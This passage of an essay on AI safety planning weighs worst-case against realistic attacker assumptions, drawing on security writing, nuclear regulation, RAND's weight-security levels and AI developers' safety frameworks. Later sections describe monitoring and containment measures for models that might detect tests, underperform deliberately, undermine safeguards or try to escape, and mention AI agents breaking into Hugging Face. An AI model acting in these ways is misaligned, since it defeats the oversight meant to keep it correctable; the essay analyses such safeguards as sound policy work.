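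The table also shows that assuming a perfect attacker is different from assuming the worst. A perfect attacker does what is best for himself, so the defender can predict him and plan around him. If she wants a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker wants, she has to choose *a* every time. That guarantees her 2, but she gives up the 3.66 she could have had against an attacker whose goals she knew.

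### Would the result hold for a more capable attacker?

These experiments are good evidence about people playing an online game for small rewards, but much weaker evidence about an AI system, because the better plans worked by exploiting human mistakes. A more capable attacker would have a higher λ, and a defence tuned to a low λ would gradually lose its advantage.

In the small example, this costs the defender little. If she prepares for a fallible attacker by tossing a coin and meets a perfect one, she gets 3.50 when she could have had 3.66. Other games are less forgiving. Yang and colleagues also tested models based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. According to this theory, people typically feel a loss about 2.25 times as strongly as a gain of the same size. If we count the penalty at gate 1 that way and leave out the theory's other adjustments,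 the gate is worth

0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3 × 2.25 = −0.70.

Many people would therefore avoid a gate that is profitable on average. A defender who knew this might move guards from gate 1 to a gate that people like better. An AI system that only calculated averages would then find gate 1 even more profitable.

AI systems make mistakes too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, spent days on a hard route and overlooked an easy one. But there is no reason to expect AI systems to make the same mistakes as people recruited online. A planner who wants to exploit an AI system's weaknesses would have to measure them in that system, and again in its successor. Until someone has done that, the safer lesson from these experiments is to avoid plans that work only if the opponent plays exactly as predicted, whether the prediction is that it will play brilliantly or that it will make mistakes.

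### Mossad or not-Mossad

James Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, divides a person's possible opponents into the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, and everyone else in his humorous column *This World of Ours* (2014). He recommends strong passwords against a former partner who wants to publish your emails, and strong passwords and the sense not to click on dubious advertisements against organised criminals. For the Mossad, he suggests magical amulets, or faking your own death and moving into a submarine, and warns that neither will help.

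The serious complaint behind Mickens's joke is that security researchers write about opponents with fantastic powers and about attacks on pacemakers that threaten very few people, while nobody has given him an automatic way to make passwords that are both strong and easy to remember. If the strong opponent will win anyway, preparing for it wastes effort that could have protected people against weaker ones.

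This argument holds if the opponent is omnipotent, as the Mossad is in the joke. Real intelligence agencies have limited budgets and can fail, as the KGB did when it duplicated one-time pads. A safeguard that makes spying more expensive may lead an agency to spy on fewer people, even if the agency can still reach anyone it badly wants to.

Gallagher, Barradas and Santos (2023) apply a more sober version of the complaint to systems that hide who is communicating with whom online. Most research on these systems assumes an opponent who can watch, or even interfere with, traffic across the whole network. Defending against one usually means delaying messages or sending fake ones, which slows the system. They worry that designers who consider only this opponent will miss good compromises between security and usefulness. A slow system may also drive users to a fast one with no protection.

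### Doing nothing has worst cases too

Schneier, who recommends the security mindset, has also written a sharp criticism of worst-case thinking. When a conference moderator asked a panel of security experts for their nightmare scenarios, most described huge attacks on power grids or banks, but Schneier said his was that people would keep talking about their nightmare scenarios.

Looking for ways a design could fail is different from acting as if the worst failure were certain. Schneier (2010) objects to the second in *Worst-Case Thinking*. He says it counts the possible harms of an action but ignores the benefits, requires anyone who proposes something to prove that disaster is impossible, and rewards ignorance, because the less people know, the more they can imagine.

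His other objection is that worst cases can support either side of an argument. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it a country might run out of electricity and collapse into anarchy. After a volcano erupted in Iceland in 2010, a plane flying near the ash might have crashed, but if planes stayed on the ground, organs for transplant would arrive too late. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a similar point about strong versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid an action until someone shows it is safe. Inaction also carries risks, so a rule that forbids every risky option would forbid doing nothing too.

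Schneier's readers showed how easily the worst case can change. One replied that the worst result of flying through the ash would be damage to whole fleets at once, not a single crash. That could leave too few planes to carry organs or anything else for months. Another pointed to the oil then pouring into the Gulf of Mexico, after an industry had treated such a disaster as unthinkable.

Schneier would like people to estimate probabilities instead. A third reader objected that there is often nothing to base these estimates on when events are unusual, and that invented probabilities can do more damage than admitting ignorance. He blamed the banking collapse partly on elegant formulas for pricing mortgage investments that had no connection with reality. This is a real problem for forecasts about superintelligence, but it doesn't favour assuming the worst case. Someone who acts as if a disaster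 were certain is also assigning it a probability, 100%, which is harder to defend than most estimates.

### Losses that nobody can undo

Defenders of worst-case planning have a good reply when one of the two possible mistakes is easier to correct than the other. If the company spends too much on safeguards, it can cut them next year, but nobody can make the customer records secret again once the agent has published them.

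Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent is dangerous, meaning it would publish the records in its first year unless strict safeguards were in place. Publication would cost the company $50 million, so the expected loss is $2.5 million. Strict safeguards cost $1 million a year. If a year is long enough to find out whether the agent is dangerous, the company should pay for them, then relax them or get rid of the agent. But if it learns nothing and keeps renewing the safeguards, by the end of the third year it will have spent $3 million to avoid an expected loss of $2.5 million.

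The argument from irreversibility is strongest for precautions that give people time to learn something. It also depends on people noticing when they are overspending, and Herley's asymmetry gives a reason to doubt that they will. A year without incidents doesn't show that the safeguards were unnecessary, so the company may keep paying for them indefinitely. The company could limit this by giving each safeguard an end date and a test of the kind Herley recommends. Anyone who wanted to renew a safeguard would have to show what it had achieved in the test.

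Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to learn from it. A reader of Schneier's essay pointed out that if we call such a loss infinite, it stays infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero, so the risk of a large enough comet would justify spending everything we have on comet defence. He suggested also considering how well a countermeasure would work and how much it would cost.

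This helps, but multiplying infinity by a small improvement still gives infinity. A planner can avoid the problem by comparing ways to prevent the same loss. If one project reduces the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points and another reduces it by 0.1 points for the same money, the second is better, however bad extinction is. A measure against an omnipotent opponent doesn't reduce the chance at all, so it isn't worth funding even if the loss would be infinite.

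Extinction is harder to compare with the losses that caution itself might cause. If a pause in AI development delayed a cure for a disease by ten years, the people who died in the meantime would be lost permanently too, so irreversibility alone doesn't answer Sunstein's point. But the survivors of an unnecessary pause could still develop the cure and the technology's other benefits, while nobody could after extinction. That difference justifies accepting considerable losses to avoid even a fairly small chance of extinction, though how small depends on probabilities that people disagree about.

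Schneier also says in his essay that anyone who proposes a change should have to justify it over the status quo. Building a superintelligence would be a very large change, so by this principle the companies that want to build one have to make the case for it. They would have to show that the benefits are worth the risk, including the risk of a mistake that nobody could correct. They wouldn't have to prove that catastrophe is impossible, which Schneier thinks is an unreasonable demand.

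## Does fear of superintelligence draw attention from nearer harms?

Many critics argue that AI systems are already doing harm that gets too little attention while politicians, donors and journalists worry about superintelligence. They are more concerned about the people harmed than about companies that waste their own money on excessive safeguards.

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 Nature editorial, argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment to tech companies and weakens the arguments for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), in *No need to wait for the future*, told readers to notice when people present science fiction as science. On the Oxford Internet Institute's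 website, where both work, they give an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) list other harms that critics consider neglected: a few companies gaining monopoly power, societies coming to depend on infrastructure those companies own, and police using AI against vulnerable groups. Other critics add biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy.

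The charge that fear of superintelligence draws attention from nearer harms combines three claims: that the fear makes the public worry less about those harms, that it takes money and researchers away from work on them, and that it leads lawmakers to neglect them. Each claim can be tested on its own, and one could be true even if the others are false.

### What people thought after reading about extinction

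Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

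Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how much they would matter if they happened. The June study asked about all three.

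The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed each rating. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The effects in bold stay significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
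| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen. Six of the seven estimates rose, though only one of those rises is clearly more than chance. The seventh, from May, fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly misses significance after the correction. That fall could be a real effect, but the larger June study found a slight rise, and its published figures are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points. Participants in June also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, whatever they had read.

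This is good evidence that one worry doesn't simply push out another in a reader's mind. But participants answered soon after reading five headlines, so the experiments can't show what years of coverage would do. The experiments also gave people extra headlines, whereas a newspaper may print a story about extinction instead of one about biased hiring software, and its readers may never hear about the software. Participants also didn't have to choose between harms, as a minister with time for only one bill would, because they could give every harm the highest rating.

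*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result leaves open how institutions set their agendas and distribute money and expertise. Hoes's claim in the University of Zurich's announcement is also more careful than the article's title, since she says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't come "automatically" at the expense of present ones.

Fear of extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to draw much of it away from nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups, argue that messages about extinction haven't led to lasting public action, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships or mental health.

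### Where the money and researchers went

The claim about money is more plausible from the start, because donors have limited budgets. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 organisations that fund AI safety, with rough figures for what they gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
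| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven others | About $32 million | About $138 million |
| Sum | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion |

These sums include some money twice, because the organisations fund one another. Coefficient's $1 billion is also for catastrophic risks in general. Even so, funding has grown enormously since 2017, when the whole field spent about $9 million, according to an estimate cited in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

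Funding to address present harms has also grown. In October 2025 ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, which will spend $500 million over five years. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025), the foundations want to reduce wealthy developers' influence over the technology. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the initiative's fields as work, education, democracy, security and the arts.

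This comes to $100 million a year, about a twentieth of the 2026 sum in the table. But Humanity AI is only one programme, and there doesn't seem to be a reliable total for what governments, universities and other foundations spend on bias, privacy or working conditions, so we can't tell from these two figures which side gets more.

They also don't show that AI safety grew at the expense of present harms. That would be true only if some donors had moved money from work on present harms to AI safety, or had given AI safety money that they would otherwise have given to that work. A July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time. Most of the growth seems to come from donors who already cared about AI safety and now give more.

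Those donors could still have spent the extra money on something else. But Coefficient supports about a dozen causes and also gives to malaria prevention, so a larger AI safety budget might take money from mosquito nets rather than from research on biased software. The label "AI safety" also covers some nearer harms. The OpenAI Foundation's programme, for example, includes cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

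The staffing figures have similar problems. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. One commenter thought the estimate was much too low because it leaves out people whose employers don't call their work AI safety. The estimate also includes people the critics might count as being on their side, such as 15 at the AI Now Institute, which reproduces Nature's editorial on its website.

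Even if all 700 additional people would otherwise have worked on present harms, which is very unlikely, we would need to know how many people work on those harms to judge whether the loss was serious. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count.

### Have lawmakers neglected present harms?

Fear of superintelligence has reached lawmakers. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis and colleagues cite this speech as a sign that the idea is shaping policy. They also cite SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from very large models, and report critics' complaint that such bills steer debate towards speculative threats. Their claim that the investor Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy is less convincing, because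 he has publicly ridiculed the idea.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI bill SB 1047 in 2024 and signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. One of his objections was that SB 1047 overlooked smaller, specialised models that might do as much damage as larger ones. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also took the critics' side. It called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer threats, such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

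Since then, lawmakers have acted on both kinds of harm. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. It also passed SB 243 that year, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York has also enacted laws of both kinds, the RAISE Act on severe harm from the most advanced models and another law on companion chatbots.

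The EU's AI Act covers both present harms and risks from more advanced AI. Since February 2025 it has banned several present-day practices, including social scoring (rating people on their behaviour and then treating them worse in unrelated matters). Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among them. The Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, start later.

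These laws show that legislatures can deal with chatbots and catastrophic risks in the same year, but not how strict the rules on chatbots or hiring software would have been if nobody had feared superintelligence. Critics could make this argument much stronger by finding a bill on present harms that lost votes, staff or its place in the queue to a bill on future risks, but Bareis and colleagues don't offer such an example.

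### What the distraction argument has to prove

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from editorials, news reports and blogs. It starts from four supposed effects of talking about extinction: more hype and investment, more influence for executives who want to regulate themselves, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for the future. It then assumes these effects distract people from present harms.

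Swoboda and colleagues doubt both steps of the argument. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and for much of the fear. Tech executives would be influential even if nobody talked about extinction, and executives in industries such as tobacco have usually played down dangers. Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention to one harm always takes attention from another, since regulating today's systems may help prevent later disasters.

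They are more convincing about causes than about results. To show that people haven't neglected present harms, they rely partly on Grunewald's *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023), which gives evidence that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew and that AI ethics organisations kept their funding. But present harms could get more attention every year and still get less than they would have without the fear of superintelligence. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call to pause AI development.

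Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias may want developers to remove abusive and prejudiced text from training data, but someone worried about extinction may consider that useless.

Bareis and colleagues argue instead from the general principle that public attention is limited, so resources spent on one possible future inevitably come from another future or from a present problem. This is true of a fixed budget, but it would count just as much against a campaign about deepfakes, which also uses attention that could go to biased policing. As evidence, they reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed practical conditions such as chips, data centres and who owns them. That may be a good criticism of the papers, but it doesn't show that anyone neglected nearer harms because of them.

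To succeed, the argument needs a limited supply of money or attention, uses that compete for it, and a reason to think that it would do more good against present harms. Suppose a donor gives an extra dollar to work on superintelligence, and a fraction *d* of that dollar would otherwise have gone to present harms. The rest would have stayed in the bank. If a dollar does *s* units of good against superintelligence and *p* units against present harms, the donation changes the total by

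*s* − *dp*.

If *s* is half of *p*, the donation does more harm than good only when more than half of it would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. If 30% would have, the donor still does some good, though less than by giving the whole dollar to that work. We can't work out *d* from the funding figures. To estimate it, someone would have to ask donors what else they considered funding, or compare similar donors' giving before and after they became worried about superintelligence.

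Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replies to Nature by asking why we shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks. The experiments suggest that people can care about both, but money donated to address one can't also go to the other. A better reply is that some work helps with both. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms from AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, misinformation could make it harder for a country to respond to a deadly pandemic. The agents that broke into Hugging Face caused present-day harm in a way that also worries people who fear superintelligence.

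People disagree most about *s*. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the fast.ai website, responds to a public statement in which AI researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It argues that the executives should have shut down their data centres if they believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. This is a fair challenge to the executives, but a danger many years away can still need work now if the work will take that long.

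The criticisms that Bareis and colleagues make of the 81 papers also matter to the distraction argument, because *s* is small if a catastrophe is very unlikely. A critic who says the money is in the wrong place first has to persuade people that the risk is low, or that the work does little to reduce it.

### The narrower assumption of an unlimited opponent

Fear of superintelligence is much broader than the assumption that an opponent will find every loophole. A donor can fear superintelligence and pay only for safeguards against opponents with limited abilities. An engineer can assume an unlimited opponent when checking a software agent, without expecting superintelligence in her lifetime. Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines about catastrophe, and the funding and staffing figures cover AI safety as a whole. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether the narrower assumption displaces work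 on present harms.

The staff list suggests that worst-case planning can't take much attention away from nearer harms. Of the 620 people counted at active technical organisations, four are listed under theoretical AI safety, all at the Alignment Research Center, which published the game between a builder and a breaker. Another eight are listed under agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and act. Together they make up about 2% of the total. Most of the others run experiments on subjects such as language models and jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules), and this work also helps prevent misuse today.

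The 2% is only a rough guide, because some of those 12 people may never assume an unlimited opponent and some of the other 608 sometimes do. How people use the assumption matters too. An engineer who uses it to find a forgotten database password has also protected her customers from ordinary thieves. A theorist who spends five years on a proof with no present use could have spent them studying biased hiring software, though many theorists would probably have chosen pure mathematics.

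## How strong an opponent should a plan assume?

Few people who work on AI safety study opponents without limits, but anyone who assumes a weaker opponent has to decide how weak. Nuclear engineers faced a similar choice in the 1950s. They could always imagine a worse accident than the one they had prepared for, so they had to set a limit if anyone was to build a reactor.

### The worst accident that experts found believable

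In 1950, advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) proposed that nobody should live within 0.01 × √*P* miles of a reactor, where *P* is its heat output in kilowatts. A large modern reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, so the rule would require about 17 empty miles in every direction. Power companies wanted to build much closer to their customers, and engineers made this possible by enclosing reactors in strong, nearly airtight buildings.

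The AEC then judged sites by the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident experts believed could really happen. For most reactors this was a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. Under guidance from 1962, engineers assumed that half the reactor's radioactive iodine would escape into the building, and that the building would stay intact.

Designers now had a fixed target, but they didn't have to prepare for anything the experts didn't consider credible. The target also became less adequate as reactors grew. By 1966 the AEC's advisers had realised that if the cooling failed in a very large reactor, the molten fuel might break through the building. The AEC responded by demanding better emergency cooling.

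Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which analyzed many possible accidents instead of only the worst one and estimated how likely each was. Suppose a pump fails to start once in 1,000 tries and its backup once in 100. If they fail independently, both fail once in 100,000 tries. But if a fire also disables both once in 10,000 tries, they fail together about 11 times in 100,000, about 10 of those times because of a fire. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire of this kind with a candle he was using to look for air leaks.

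Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. For 100 reactors running for 30 years, that implies a 14% chance of at least one meltdown. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that the team had greatly understated the study's uncertainty. The study was more useful for finding likely causes than for estimating the total risk. The team found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that designers had concentrated on. In 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

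It left out sabotage because nobody had a good way to estimate how likely it was. A saboteur would choose the easiest way to disable both pumps, so the plant's guards would learn very little from the figure of 11 in 100,000.

### The attacker that a power plant must defeat

For sabotage, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) specifies the attackers that a protected site must be able to defeat, called the design basis threat. The NRC took over licensing from the AEC in 1975. The public version of the threat describes well-trained attackers who may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and help from an employee. The NRC keeps details such as the number of attackers secret. Mock attackers test the guards at each plant at least once every three years.

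The NRC has raised this limit after attacks. In February 1993 a man drove through the gate at Three Mile Island and crashed into the turbine building, and less than three weeks later terrorists blew up a van under the World Trade Center. In 1994 the NRC added vehicle bombs to the threats that plants must defend against. It raised the limit again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its 2007 rule covers cyberattacks and simultaneous attacks by several teams. Waiting for an attack before raising the limit is tolerable only if people can survive the first attack that exceeds it.

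The limit also depends on what a private company can afford. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that the NRC's staff had removed some weapons from a draft after hearing from the industry. The office said this made it look as if the staff had considered what the industry was willing to pay for, as well as what terrorists might do.

The law puts one class of attacker outside the limit. In the 1960s an objector to a nuclear plant at Turkey Point in Florida argued that it should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. The AEC responded with a 1967 rule, still in force, that licensees don't have to design against attacks by "an enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or anyone else. It reasoned that defending the country was the government's job and that no power company could do it.

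Others are responsible for much of what lies beyond the limit. The armed forces deal with enemy states, and airport security is supposed to stop hijackers. Nuclear plants also have to prepare for some events that they aren't expected to prevent. Emergency plans cover people living within about 10 miles. After a tsunami disabled the backup power at Japan's Fukushima plant in 2011, the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable equipment for events worse than the ones they were designed for. A company can do the same by deciding in advance what it will do, and whom it will call, if an opponent is stronger than it assumed.

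### RAND's five classes of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, applies a similar idea to AI companies. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. RAND defines five security levels, each by the strongest class of attacker it would probably stop.

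| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

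The levels let a company say which thieves it expects to stop, which is more informative than calling its security strong. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought no company could reach level 5 without years of work and help from the government.

Outsiders can't easily tell which level a developer has reached, partly because detailed evidence would help attackers. In May 2025 Anthropic said its new protections for Claude Opus 4 should stop criminal groups, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and states that targeted the company specifically. This is close to the line the AEC drew in 1967, although no law makes a government agency responsible for the attackers Anthropic excluded. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended level 2 in 2025 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks and level 4 for models that could take over the work of AI research teams. No leading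 developer seems to have shown publicly that it has reached level 5.

RAND also classifies attackers by people and money, and AI systems change what an amateur can buy for $1,000. In AISI's tests, a model could sometimes complete a break-in that would take a professional about 20 hours. An attacker who rents that skill may have a level 1 budget but attack like someone from level 2 or 3, so a company that measures its opponents by headcount will gradually underestimate them.

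### Which opponent do AI developers assume?

The attackers RAND considers are people who want to steal the model. Developers also have to consider people who misuse it and the possibility that the model itself is the opponent.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, plans for a system as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of mental work. As a first defence, developers train the system to have acceptable aims. As a second, they suppose that this has failed and treat the system like an untrustworthy employee, monitoring it and restricting its access. The Omni Test has two layers for a similar reason. But Shah and colleagues also assume that progress is roughly continuous, meaning that ability won't jump sharply without a correspondingly large increase in computing power or research. Developers could then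 discover where a defence is weakening before a much stronger system arrives.

Anthropic's many barriers are meant for systems of about human-expert ability. In February 2026, the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor, it also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's caution therefore depends partly on its rivals, however capable it assumes the AI to be.

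OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability thresholds. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* itself requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risk from a High-capability model before deploying it. For a Critical-capability model, OpenAI must also do so during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

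OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI systems that improve themselves. It lists undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming in tests separately, as subjects for research, because OpenAI did not yet think they met its criteria for full tracking, which include being plausible and measurable. These are two of the abilities that matter most if the model itself is the opponent. Requiring an ability to be measurable is a problem for anyone planning against an opponent that hides, because hiding makes an ability harder to measure.

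Events in 2026 led OpenAI to focus more on the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated a model Critical for the first time, because with suitable tools Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had begun raising its precautions before it was sure that Astra was Critical. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company already required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in tests. When it found on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to everything Astra did with tools.

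Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

### Safety cases and what they leave out

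A safety case has to argue that safeguards like these make a system safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI companies did.

The safety argument for early AI models could be very short. In an older research plan, AISI wrote that existing models weren't capable enough to cause irreversible loss of human control, so tests showing this were sufficient. A safety case of this kind assumes a weak opponent and stops working when the opponent gets stronger. OpenAI can no longer rely on it for hacking with Astra.

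On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

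The guidelines assume a model that might cheat, detect tests, escape and cover its tracks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would measure how often a model detects that it is being tested, and set a level at which they would stop. They would also keep records of its actions that nobody could alter later, and use partly trained versions of the new model to attack the system meant to contain it. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that any one of several senior managers could veto a run, and that a run would pause automatically if nobody answered an urgent alert in time.

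The guidelines cover only training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers released models and some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight. A company that rents an agent from OpenAI therefore can't rely on the training guidelines to show that the agent is safe in its own office.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought fully implementing the guidelines would be a huge improvement but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about listing risks one by one, and would count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. I think he is right about attempts. If a company records only successful escapes, it will have no incidents on record until a model is good enough to escape,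 which is too late to raise its estimate of the model.

OpenAI had gone further by November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says it trains frontier models with no live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, break out or contact agents they should be isolated from. The opponent in these tests is at the measured frontier, which is a sensible starting point. But the tests can miss an escape route that only the next model could find, and the models doing the testing might hold back.

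Outside assessors may help with the second problem. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims, including that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. The first claim offers little reassurance without the second, because a company that couldn't detect subversion would also report none. thezvi welcomes the project but says it falls short of Sam Altman's earlier promise of assessors with the same access as employees.

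The last major proposal of the year would limit how strong the opponent can become. In a plan that the Greek site InfoCom reported on 1 December, OpenAI's leaders suggest common limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could lose control of even a system with the right aims if they could no longer understand what it was doing. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved.

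If everyone respected such limits, planners would know roughly how strong an opponent to prepare for. But OpenAI leaves open who would enforce them. The proposed measure is based on perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at finding loopholes while staying under the limit. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code.

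### Nearcasting and abrupt change

All these plans reason mostly from existing systems. Holden Karnofsky calls one version of this nearcasting. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he defines it as answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world otherwise similar to today's. He uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that could change the world profoundly, for example by automating most scientific research.

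His standard example is an imaginary company called Magma. Its leaders expect to be able to build such a system within about a year, using trial and error guided by human ratings. They can delay for 6 to 24 months to make it safer without a less careful competitor overtaking them. These details are probably wrong, but they let people ask what Magma should do with those months. Without them, people would have to plan for an AI that might arrive at any time, by any method, in a society they can't picture, and they can't do that usefully.

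Karnofsky gives two further reasons to nearcast. If transformative AI arrives soon, the world will probably still look like today's and people will have had the least time to prepare, so a plan for that case is especially valuable. People can also repeat a nearcast every few years and see how their conclusions change, though he doesn't consider this a good way to learn from experience. One commenter similarly disliked the name because election forecasters who "nowcast" have a record of results to learn from, which nearcasters lack.

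If change is abrupt, nearcasting can go wrong in two ways. First, the world may have changed by the time the AI arrives. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes one path on which AI speeds up the economy first, so that by the time anyone can build a system as generally capable as people, AI is a much bigger political issue and governments may be struggling to keep up. Second, the AI may be far ahead of anything anyone has tested. This could happen on another path, where AI systems quietly improve AI research first. Nearcasting would then describe the outside world well, because it would still look much as it does now.

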